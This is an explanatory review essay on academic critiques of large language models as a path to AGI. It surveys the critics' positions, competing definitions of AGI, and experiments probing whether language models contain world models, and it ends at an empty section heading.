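# Academic and independent critiques of large language models as a route to AGI, and how far the critics agree

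## What the critics mean by the LLM route, and who they are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are trying to build one by extending large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A loose group of researchers in machine learning, cognitive science and linguistics, most of them outside those companies, think the attempt will fail. Some argue that text carries too little information about the physical world, others that the models fail on problems unlike their training data or that they stop learning when training ends. The strength of these objections depends on what counts as "extending" an LLM, because the systems of 2026 contain much that the chatbots of 2022 lacked.

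### From next-token prediction to agents

An LLM works on tokens, units of text a word or part of a word long. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training runs through a very large body of text, compares those probabilities at each position with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that fix what it computes) so as to lower the loss:

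L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens and xₜ is the token at position t. The loss is low when the network assigns high probability to the text people wrote. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness. To produce text, the trained model picks a token according to its probabilities, appends it to the input and runs again. Defenders of the method observe that predicting text well can require considerable ability, since a system that can do a proof can more easily guess its last line. Critics answer that some simpler regularity in the text will often work as well.

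Developers then train the model further. One step uses people's ratings of answers to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Another produces a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In this step, the model receives a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics question, and writes many attempts. A verifier, a separate program that checks answers, gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. In a common version of the method, training raises the probability of attempts that beat the average for that problem and lowers the probability of the rest. If 3 attempts in 16 succeed, the average is about 0.19, so each success gets a weight of +0.81 and each failure a weight of −0.19. Pretraining favours text that resembles what people wrote, while reward training favours whatever leads to a correct answer, including solutions that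 no person ever wrote down. However, the method needs a verifier, and verifiers are plentiful for mathematics and code but scarce for most other work.

The model still only turns text into text. The software around it, called a harness, supplies tools, memory and instructions. The harness sends the model the task and a record of events so far. The model may respond with a request to run a program or open a file. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the task ends or the budget runs out. When the record exceeds the model's input limit, the harness shortens it or moves notes into files. The weights normally stay fixed throughout, so anything the system learns during the task is stored in the record and the files.

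### Three claims under one name

"The LLM route" is the claim that extending systems built around an LLM will lead to AGI, but people use the term for at least three claims of very different strength. The *scaling-only* claim is that training bigger networks on more text with more computing power will produce AGI, using the next-token objective alone. The *extended* claim adds reward training, tools and a harness, with an LLM still at the centre. The *component* claim is only that AGI will contain a language model, perhaps beside parts that nobody has built yet.

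Informed optimists now defend the extended claim, and evidence against the scaling-only claim does not necessarily count against it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American policy institute RAND, describes the optimists' position as scaling plus tool use, retrieval and written-out reasoning, with incremental changes to the architecture.

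Seven critics recur in this debate.

| Critic | Affiliation (LeCun's as of October 2026, the others' as of 2025) | Research method | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | New York University; executive chairman of AMI Labs | Designs and trains neural networks, chiefly for images and video | LLMs cannot predict the consequences of actions, so they cannot plan |
| Gary Marcus | New York University, emeritus | Cognitive psychology; analysis of failure cases | Neural networks without explicit symbols fail on unfamiliar cases |
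| Melanie Mitchell | Santa Fe Institute | Controlled tests of analogy and abstraction in people and machines | Right answers often rest on shortcuts instead of concepts |
| François Chollet | Co-founder of Ndea and of the ARC Prize Foundation | Designs tests made of unfamiliar tasks | Skill bought with training data is not intelligence |
| Subbarao Kambhampati | Arizona State University | Formal planning problems with automatic checking | LLMs propose plausible plans but cannot vouch for them |
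| Richard Sutton | University of Alberta; Keen Technologies | Theory and algorithms of learning from reward | LLMs imitate people instead of learning from their own experience |
| Emily Bender | University of Washington | Linguistic analysis and argument | Fluent text does not require understanding |

All seven deny the scaling-only claim. They part company over the other two.

LeCun denies the extended claim. In January 2026 he ruled out reaching human-level intelligence by "scaling up or refining the current paradigm", according to The Indian Express' *‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun calls AGI overrated*, and "refining" plausibly includes reward training and tools. He does grant that LLMs are strong where language supports reasoning, and names code, mathematics and law in remarks that Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reported in February. Observer's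 *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reported that at a Paris conference in June he allowed that better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way". That brief stage remark is weak evidence of a softer position, and the following month he was again presenting LLMs as a dead end, according to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

Marcus also denies the extended claim. Sarma and colleagues place him at the sceptical end of those who expect a change of paradigm, as someone who doubts how far deep learning as a whole can go. But he has long wanted to combine neural networks with explicit symbols, which is consistent with the component claim. Kambhampati endorses the component claim. He would have a language model propose plans and an outside verifier accept or reject them. Chollet has shifted somewhat. When OpenAI's reasoning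 model o3 did well on his ARC test in December 2024, he called it a real advance in adapting to new tasks but denied that it was AGI, so he objects less to the extended claim than to scaling alone. Mitchell's experiments test what existing models do, and she has mostly avoided predicting what later ones cannot do.

Sutton comes closest to denying that LLMs could be even a component of AGI. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he disputed that imitating human text gives a learning agent a useful starting point. Bender rejects AGI as a goal, so she has little reason to ask which route to it is right.

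Some people at the companies that make today's models also doubt that these models are enough for AGI. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI and that one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). Most of the seven critics would accept his list of gaps, which were learning from a few examples, continuous learning, long-term memory, better reasoning and planning. He still gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade, so someone can deny that present LLMs are enough and still expect AGI soon.

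LLMs could also lead to AGI indirectly, by helping to invent a different architecture that succeeds where they fall short. Sarma and colleagues report a strong form of the pessimistic case that rules this out too, because such inventions take conceptual leaps that current systems cannot reliably make. If that claim about conceptual leaps is wrong, a critic could be right about the limits of the LLM architecture and still be wrong about when AGI will arrive.

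### Who stands to gain

LeCun made many of his best-known statements while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. In May 2025 he told an interviewer that scaling up LLMs would not produce human-level AI (quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*). Meta was then spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres for such models, and in Kahn's report LeCun says his view made him unpopular there. He left in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which develops world models, internal representations that a system can use to predict how a situation will change. According to Observer, the company raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos.

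So LeCun now gains if investors come to think LLMs are a dead end. He held that opinion before he had the stake, which is evidence against money being its source. But he did not hold it before his research programme began. AMI started as an internal project at Meta, and a scientist can be attached to a programme without owning shares in it. His dispute with the other side has also become personal. He called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded" in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

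Other critics have also founded or joined AI companies. Chollet left Google in 2024 and co-founded Ndea, which pursues a different kind of learning system. Sutton joined Keen Technologies, an AGI start-up, in 2023. Marcus co-founded two AI companies, one of which Uber bought in 2016.

The sums on the opposite side are far larger. Amodei, whose company sells the models in question, predicted at Davos that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two. Sarma and colleagues note that the reasoning is circular, because the firms that invest most are often those that forecast AGI soonest, and their spending is then treated as independent confirmation of their forecasts.

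### What would count as AGI

A prediction that LLMs will not reach AGI means little without a definition of AGI, and definitions differ. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by LeCun, sorts them by whether a system must be able to *do* tasks or to *learn* them, and by how wide the range of tasks is.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains taken from psychometrics, the science of mental testing, and gives each system a percentage score. Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how little experience and built-in knowledge a system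 needs to learn new skills, given how different those skills are from what it already knows. His measure has no fixed pass mark, so calling a system AGI under it requires a comparison with people.

A system trained on millions of examples of every job might do most paid work better than the people now paid for it, yet forget each day's work overnight. It would meet OpenAI's definition but fall short on Hendrycks's, which includes long-term memory as a domain, and score badly on Chollet's because it needed so much experience to learn each skill. A second system that knew almost nothing but could master any unfamiliar game in minutes would be of no use to employers, yet it would score high on Chollet's measure.

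Assessments of real systems also differ. Sarma and colleagues give Hendrycks's scores as 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, with severe deficits in long-term memory. A few months later, Eddy Keming Chen and three academic colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues cite this claim and another like it as evidence of confusion over the term "AGI".

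Some critics have helped to define what counts as AGI. Marcus co-authored the Hendrycks definition, and Chollet wrote his own. LeCun and his co-authors assess the rival definitions for consistency, feasibility and measurability, and find that each falls short on at least one. They want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the capacity to learn to outperform people at any human task and to learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by the speed of learning.

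LeCun's dislike of the word "general" is separate from his forecast about LLMs, though he often voices both at once. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* noticed that he denies AGI exists as a concept while expecting machines to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. Such machines would count as AGI under most definitions.

### A disagreement within one university

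On 4 July 2026 LeCun (2026) replied to a post on X by Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher who also works at New York University. LeCun wrote that "we still don't have level-5 self-driving cars", which would drive anywhere without human help, or any that learn to drive in a few hours as teenagers do. He added that there are no household robots that can do what a ten-year-old does at the first request, and no robots nearly as smart as a house cat. He ended, "The G in AGI is nonsense." His examples all concern machines that act in the physical world, so they count heavily against a definition of AGI that includes physical work, but much less against one limited to desk work.

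Wilson had set out the opposite view of generality two years earlier. Wilson (2024), in *How do we build a general intelligence?*, took on the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that every learning method does equally well when one averages over all possible datasets, each as likely as any other. People sometimes infer that a general learner is impossible. Wilson's reply is that real data are nothing like a random draw from all possible datasets. They are highly structured, and much of the structure recurs from one problem to the next, so a single learner with a preference for simple explanations can do well on a wide variety of them. He supports this with a bound:

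R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(K(h)·log 2 + log(1/δ)) / 2n]

R(h) is the error rate of a rule h on new data, and R̂(h) is its error rate on the n training examples. K(h) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses the rule, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For a rule of 10,000 bits, a million examples and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.06, so the rule's error rate on new data will be at most about six percentage points higher than in training, however many other rules the learner could have chosen. As evidence that language models have the right preference, Wilson reports that GPT-3 gives simple sequences exponentially higher probability than complex ones, and that LLMs can forecast numerical time series without being trained to do so.

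Goldfeder and colleagues appeal to the same theorems and conclude that a truly general system is infeasible. They disagree with Wilson partly because they mean generality over everything computable, while he means generality over the problems the world presents. Hassabis had drawn a similar distinction in December 2025, when he said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. LeCun and his co-authors replied that people, with finite memory and time, achieve neither. They also disagree with Wilson on a factual question, because they expect specialised systems to beat a generalist at each important task, whereas he sees a trend towards single models that do many things.

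Wilson's argument refutes an alleged proof of impossibility, but it does not show that LLMs will suffice. The bound assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data, and several critics object to what happens when they do not. Wilson was also not predicting AGI in every sense of the term, since on his final slide he put an algorithm that could propose a theory like general relativity more than a hundred years away. Hassabis requires the highest levels of human scientific creativity for AGI, and by that standard Wilson's 2024 estimate was more pessimistic than most critics'.

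### The case that LLMs will suffice

The general case for the extended claim starts from scaling laws, regularities that relate a model's loss to the resources used to train it. In the simplest form, the loss L is proportional to C^(−α), where C is computing power. With α at 0.05, close to the value that Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted at OpenAI in 2020, each doubling of C cuts the loss by about 3.4%. The pattern has held over several orders of magnitude, and Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power behind leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Optimists add that nobody has given a principled reason why the pattern should break at any particular scale.

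The other half of the case is that the same systems perform competently in coding, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, whereas earlier AI programs each did one thing. On MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, scores rose from about 44% for GPT-3 in 2020 to over 86% for several models by 2024. On the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, they rose from roughly 8% for OpenAI's o1 to 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. The evaluation organisation METR measures the time horizon of AI agents, which is how long skilled humans need for tasks that the agents complete with a 50% success rate. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and reached nearly five hours with Claude Opus 4.5. METR's later measurements are higher.

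Sarma and colleagues also give the pessimistic case. Test questions leak into training data and inflate scores. One estimate is that language models will use up the stock of good public human text between 2026 and 2032, and whether machine-made text can replace it is an open question. Loss is also an indirect measure of ability, because a law that predicts how well a model will guess the next token does not predict which abilities will come with the improvement. The lack of a known reason for progress to stop is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, since extrapolating a trend cannot show when it will plateau. But if a system keeps improving across many fields at once, the burden is on the critics to name an ability that will not improve and to explain how anyone could tell.

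The review's authors disclose that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of its prose, with people directing, checking and revising. They list outdated information among the faults they had to correct, but at least one instance remains. The published text calls LeCun Meta's chief AI scientist, although it also covers events of February 2026, three months after he left. All three models come from companies committed to the LLM route. The authors found no pattern of errors leaning one way, though they stayed alert to blind spots that the models might share.

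Both camps expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so higher scores alone will not settle the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues say the informative evidence will come from how models with training runs costing $10 billion or more perform on unfamiliar reasoning problems, causal questions, and long, multi-step tasks. Robust gains on these would favour the optimists, while persistent brittleness despite the extra computing power would favour the critics. They add that designing tests to separate real generalisation from clever interpolation is itself an unsolved problem.

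## Whether language models have a model of the world

Critics often explain such brittleness by saying that LLMs have no world model. In their view, an LLM has learned how words follow one another but not how the things those words describe behave. Other researchers report finding world models inside language models. Both sides can be right because they use the term for different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists meanings ranging from video generators and learned simulators to the policies agents use to choose actions.

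### Four meanings of "world model"

A *decodable state* is a pattern in a network's internal activity from which an observer can read off the current situation, such as the position of the pieces on a board. A *simulator* predicts how the situation will change. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, write it as a probability distribution:

p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

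Given the environment's state s and an agent's action a at time t, the model assigns probabilities to the next state, the agent's next observation o and the reward r.

A *causal model* represents the mechanism behind the change, so it still gives correct answers when someone interferes with the mechanism or asks what would have happened otherwise. Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be next month, but working out its path after a collision requires Newton's laws. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reserves the term "world model" for the kind of knowledge Newton's laws provide. *Physical common sense*, unlike the other three, is a body of knowledge, such as the facts that cups fall when nobody holds them, water spills, and a toy behind a cushion still exists.

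A system can have one of these without the others. A program can simulate a spreadsheet perfectly but have no physical common sense, and a network may contain a decodable board state without being able to predict how an unusual move would change it. When LeCun says that LLMs lack a world model, he mostly means a simulator of the physical world, while researchers who claim to have found world models in LLMs have usually found a decodable state.

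### The argument from bandwidth

LeCun argues that human-level intelligence requires a model of the continuous physical world, that a system can learn such a model only from data that record the world in detail, and that text records too little of it. Zidan and colleagues likewise write that LLMs work in a discrete space of relatively few dimensions and so lack a grounded understanding of a continuous, high-dimensional world.

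To show the size of the gap, LeCun compares an LLM with a four-year-old child. In a version from 2024, the LLM trains on 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, which is 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them, and he assumes that each carries 10 bytes a second:

5.8 × 10⁷ s × 2 × 10⁶ fibres × 10 bytes/s ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

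LeCun's earlier figures imply that a four-year-old child has taken in more than fifty times as much data as an LLM. In later talks he assumed that each optic nerve fibre carries one byte per second and that the LLM's training corpus contains 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each. The totals are then nearly equal, at about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes for the child and 0.9 × 10¹⁴ for the LLM. He can still say that four years of seeing supply as much data as most of the public text in existence, but the ratio has fallen by a factor of more than forty.

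Raw bytes are a poor measure because most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before. If visual data can shrink a hundredfold without important loss and text can shrink fivefold, the 2024 figures become 1.2 × 10¹³ and 4 × 10¹² bytes, a ratio of three. A hundredfold is probably too generous, since the retina already compresses the signal from roughly a hundred million receptors into a million fibres per eye. LeCun replies that redundancy helps a learner, because data with no repeated structure would contain nothing to learn. He is right, but this also means that a count of bytes, compressed or not, does not measure how much a learner can gain from them.

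Data are useful to the extent that they reduce uncertainty about what the system will later have to predict. Text is far better for some things. One sentence conveys that smoking causes lung cancer, which no child could discover by looking. A few seconds of video are better than any description for others, such as how a shirt will hang when somebody lifts it by one sleeve. Children born blind are also a problem for LeCun's byte count, because they receive almost none of the visual data it includes, yet they learn to reason and to find their way around. They can still touch things, and feel and hear the results of their actions. The opportunity to act may therefore be more important than the amount of visual data.

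The argument applies only to systems trained on text alone, and developers now train many leading models on images as well, and some on video. Someone who defends the extended claim can accept every premise and still propose training on more kinds of data.

### The argument from interventions

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, distinguishes seeing from doing. The probability of Y when one observes X, written P(Y | X), can differ from the probability of Y when somebody makes X happen, written P(Y | do(X)). Observational data alone do not generally determine the second probability.

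Suppose a factory log records whether a lamp is lit and whether a machine is running. Both are on in 45% of the entries, both are off in 45%, only the lamp is on in 5%, and only the machine is on in 5%. When the lamp is lit, the machine is running 90% of the time. If the lamp is a signal that starts the machine, then switching on the lamp gives a 90% chance that the machine will run. If the machine lights the lamp, then switching on the lamp by hand has no effect on the machine, and the chance that it is running stays at 50%. The log looks the same in both cases, so a longer log would not show which one is true.

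Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues argue in *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) that because training text is a passive, static record, an LLM captures correlations and struggles to predict the results of its own actions. They consider a simulator better suited to this task because it takes the action as an explicit input.

The premise that text merely records observations is weak, because people also write down the results of experiments and their beliefs about causes. One line in a manual can settle whether the lamp is only an indicator. Pearl conceded in a 2023 interview that LLMs learn from authors who already have causal models of the world. An LLM can use those models, but only where someone has written the answer down. Reward training with tools weakens the premise further, since an LLM that runs a command and receives the output has carried out an intervention. Alaswad and colleagues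 themselves acknowledge that a simulator trained only on passive observations may learn spurious correlations. Pearl's distinction therefore separates kinds of training data more than it separates LLMs from other designs.

Their experiment has a similar difficulty. They wrote the rules of a new game, FLUX, in ordinary language, turned the rules into an explicit simulator, and trained reinforcement-learning agents inside it. These agents won about 79% of their games, whereas LLMs that played from the text won 11%, often after making invalid moves or losing track of the state. But the agents had practised the game and received its exact state, and the LLMs had neither advantage. The result is good evidence that practice and an accurate record of the state help a player, but it cannot show that text prediction caused the LLMs' poor results. The experiment also offers some support for text, since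 the written rules were enough to specify the whole simulator.

### The argument from form and meaning

Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, made the best-known version of the grounding argument in 2020. They use "form" for the observable part of language, the marks or sounds, and "meaning" for the relation between a form and something outside language, mainly what the speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning because it has access to only one side of that relation.

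They illustrate this with an octopus. Two people on separate desert islands talk over an undersea cable, and an octopus listens in until it can predict how each will reply. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. Its small talk is convincing. But when a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

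Current chatbots answer such questions sensibly. Their training text covers bears and weapons at length, whereas the octopus had overheard only two people, so a large body of form can supply more than the story suggests. Someone who shares Bender's view can answer that fluent advice is still form. This reply preserves the claim about meaning, but if correct behaviour is not evidence that a system grasps meaning, then a failure to grasp meaning does not by itself predict incorrect behaviour. The argument is then no longer relevant to whether LLMs will meet a definition of AGI based on performance.

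Bender and Koller also describe a system that reads a great deal of Java code without seeing what the programs do, and say that it could not learn to run them. Developers now train models on the results of running code, which that system never saw. This training goes beyond form in Bender and Koller's sense, so their argument applies most directly to the claim that scaling alone will lead to AGI.

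### A board inside the network

A board game offers a cleaner test of what a network can learn from form, because the researcher knows what the symbols stand for. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello, a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, and the trapped discs change colour, so the legal moves depend on the colours of discs all over the board. The researchers trained a small GPT-type network, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They gave it no rules, no picture of the board and no information about which squares were neighbours.

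After training on 20 million random legal games, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed from the training data all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict from the network's internal activity whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probe got about 1.7% of the squares wrong, while the same kind of probe applied to an untrained network got about a quarter wrong.

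A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the network's internal activity until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. If the network relies on this board, its predictions should change to the moves that are legal after the edit. They did, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 for the unedited predictions compared with the same legal moves. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce, with an average of 0.06 errors against 2.59.

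Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network stores the board in a simpler way than Li and colleagues had thought. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the network's activity, is about 75% accurate when trained to distinguish black from white, but 99.6% accurate when trained to distinguish "mine" from "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. Adding a vector to the activity is then enough to change the colour of a disc in the stored board. They also found that late in the game the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so it seems to use shortcuts alongside the board at that stage.

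Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report matching the models' features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned similar features.

These results refute the claim that next-token training can produce only a list of surface correlations. They are weaker evidence against Bender and Koller's argument, because the moves of an Othello game completely determine the board, so the board is implicit in the form, whereas English sentences do not determine the state of the world they describe.

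### Routes through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of Connect Four to show that checking whether a model's next moves are legal is a weak test of whether it has a world model. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the board, yet its move is legal in over 99% of positions. Two positions may also allow the same next moves and differ only in which moves are legal much later, so a proper test has to look further ahead.

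Vafa and colleagues proposed two such tests. *Compression* checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. *Distinction* checks whether the continuations it allows differ in the right way after sequences that lead to different states. They applied both tests to networks trained on taxi routes. They built the routes from the pick-up and drop-off points of real rides, using a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The three training sets were shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with randomly altered distances, and random walks.

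| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Noisy shortest paths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

All three networks had learned the city by the older measures. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route 97% of the time between places it had not seen together. But none scored above 0.50 on compression, where a perfect model scores 1. Even the network trained on random walks failed half the time to treat two routes to the same place as equivalent.

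Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by a network's routes, using directions it generated between 6,400 pairs of places. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and added a false street only when no real street fit a generated route. The network trained on random walks did best on the tests, but its map still contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. As a control, the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network made them. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors are not just random departures from a correct map.

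The practical consequences appeared when the researchers introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's turn with a random legal one and let it continue. When they did this at 1% of steps, the share of valid routes from the shortest-paths network fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. A 40-step route has about a one-in-three chance of including at least one detour at the 1% rate, which suggests that a single forced turn was often enough to make the route invalid. The random-walk network was much more robust, and still produced valid routes 74% of the time when detours replaced three-quarters of its turns.

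All the networks learned by next-token prediction, but the one whose training data contained wandering, inefficient routes could recover from surprises. Likewise, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on the new tests, while the version trained on championship games did badly and broke down as soon as Vafa and colleagues forced unexpected moves. Expert data include few of the positions that follow a mistake. Human text contains both polished results and plenty of errors and corrections, and we can't tell from these experiments which kind of training set it resembles more.

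Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general LLMs on puzzles about the seating of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but it scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction. Qwen 1.5 had the best compression score, 0.53. These models date from 2024 or earlier and lacked the reward training of later reasoning models, so their scores are weak evidence about systems in 2026. But in a model of any generation, a perfect score on a task can coexist with an inconsistent picture of the situation.

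### Orbits without gravity

Newton's laws are useful because they apply to problems other than the one that led to them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to test what a trained network has learned. The test trains the network further on a small amount of data for a new task, then examines its predictions for cases the data doesn't cover. If the network has learned Newtonian mechanics, it should generalise to those cases in a way consistent with Newton's laws.

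A transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, with 109 million parameters learned to predict planets' positions almost perfectly after training on 10 million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens). Its R² was above 0.9999, meaning that its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. After further training on 1% of the true gravitational forces on planets in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

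For a larger version of the test, the researchers trained the network on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not depend on distance. It returned a different wrong formula for each of four other samples. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

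The comparison is somewhat unfair because the comparison model received the masses directly, while the network saw only positions. A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same orbit if they start at the same place with the same velocity, so the network could infer little about a planet's mass, which the force depends on. But the missing masses do not explain why the formulas changed from sample to sample, or why some of them left out distance.

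Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason for such failures when they returned to Othello. They trained networks to reconstruct the board, and even the wrong reconstructions often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The networks had kept what they needed for their training task and merged positions that the task did not require them to distinguish. This is not always a defect. Zidan and colleagues describe MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level with a model of only the quantities that matter for planning. Merging causes problems when a new task depends on a distinction that the old one did not require. In the Othello tests, networks that reflected the true board more closely also did better on new tasks that depended on it, such as judging which colour had more discs.

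A network's built-in assumptions also matter. Vafa and colleagues cite 2023 work in which Pablo Lemos and others recovered the law of gravity from orbital data, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. So learning to predict can lead to the underlying law if the network starts with suitable assumptions, but an ordinary transformer predicted very accurately without finding the law.

### Directions in space

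Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, tested whether Llama 3.2, an LLM with three billion parameters, represents where objects are relative to each other. They wrote sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes recovered the relation almost perfectly from the model's internal activity. When the researchers reduced that activity to its few main dimensions, opposite relations pointed in nearly opposite directions. Adding the directions for two relations, such as "above" and "right", gave a direction that was on average about 6° from the one for their combination, "diagonally above and right". In the full activity the same angles averaged 67°, so this geometry describes only a small part of what the model represents.

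Tehenan and colleagues also added the direction for a spatial relation, such as "above", to the model's internal activity and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 74.3% of 600 trials, including every trial for "above", "below" and "left" but only 5% of those for "behind". A trial counted as a success if the model produced the right word, but adding the direction for "above" might make that word more likely without moving anything in an internal scene. A stronger test would be to ask the model about a consequence, such as whether the cup would now fall off the table. Tehenan and colleagues point out that the study deals only with static arrangements. It therefore provides evidence that the state of a scene can be decoded from the model's activity, but not that the model can simulate how the scene would change.

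### What a general agent must have learned

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask what a capable agent of any design must have learned, rather than examining the inside of a particular network. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because an agent can simply react to the world itself. Richens and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a general agent does need an internal model.

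They consider an environment with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and always observes the full state. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. It counts as competent if, for each goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. By a world model they mean an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, which makes it a simulator in the sense above. The theorem states that one can calculate such an estimate, P̂, from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most:

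|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two goals. For example, a robot that pushes a sticky door could be asked to make it open either at most three times in ten pushes or more than three times, and to signal its choice with its first action. A competent robot picks the more likely outcome. By changing the threshold and noting where the choice switches, one can work out how likely the door is to open on a single push, even if the robot never calculated that probability.

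With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.24 for goals of 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps. Even an agent that often fails therefore needs an accurate model to pursue long goals. Rare events are an exception, because if P = 0.001, the bound for 101 steps is about 0.005, five times the probability itself. A competent agent may therefore know almost nothing about unlikely outcomes. Richens and colleagues also prove that when an agent pursues only immediate goals, even perfect performance reveals nothing useful about P, because the agent can pick the best action without knowing how likely it is to work.

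Under the theorem's assumptions, LeCun is right that a general agent needs a simulator. But under the same assumptions, an LLM agent that became competent at long and varied goals in some environment would have learned a simulator of that environment, however it had been trained. The claim that LLMs have no world model would therefore not be an independent reason to think that they will never be general agents.

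This does not show that current LLMs have such a model. The theorem assumes an agent that is competent across a family of goals. High scores on selected benchmarks do not establish that competence, and the theorem does not address whether text can produce it. A model that only predicts the next token pursues no goals, so neither result applies to it directly. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, which LLM agents rarely do, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to remove that restriction. Even so, the theorem concerns only the environment in which the agent is competent, so an agent that is very good with a computer terminal need not have learned anything about physical objects such as doors.

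### Language models trained as simulators

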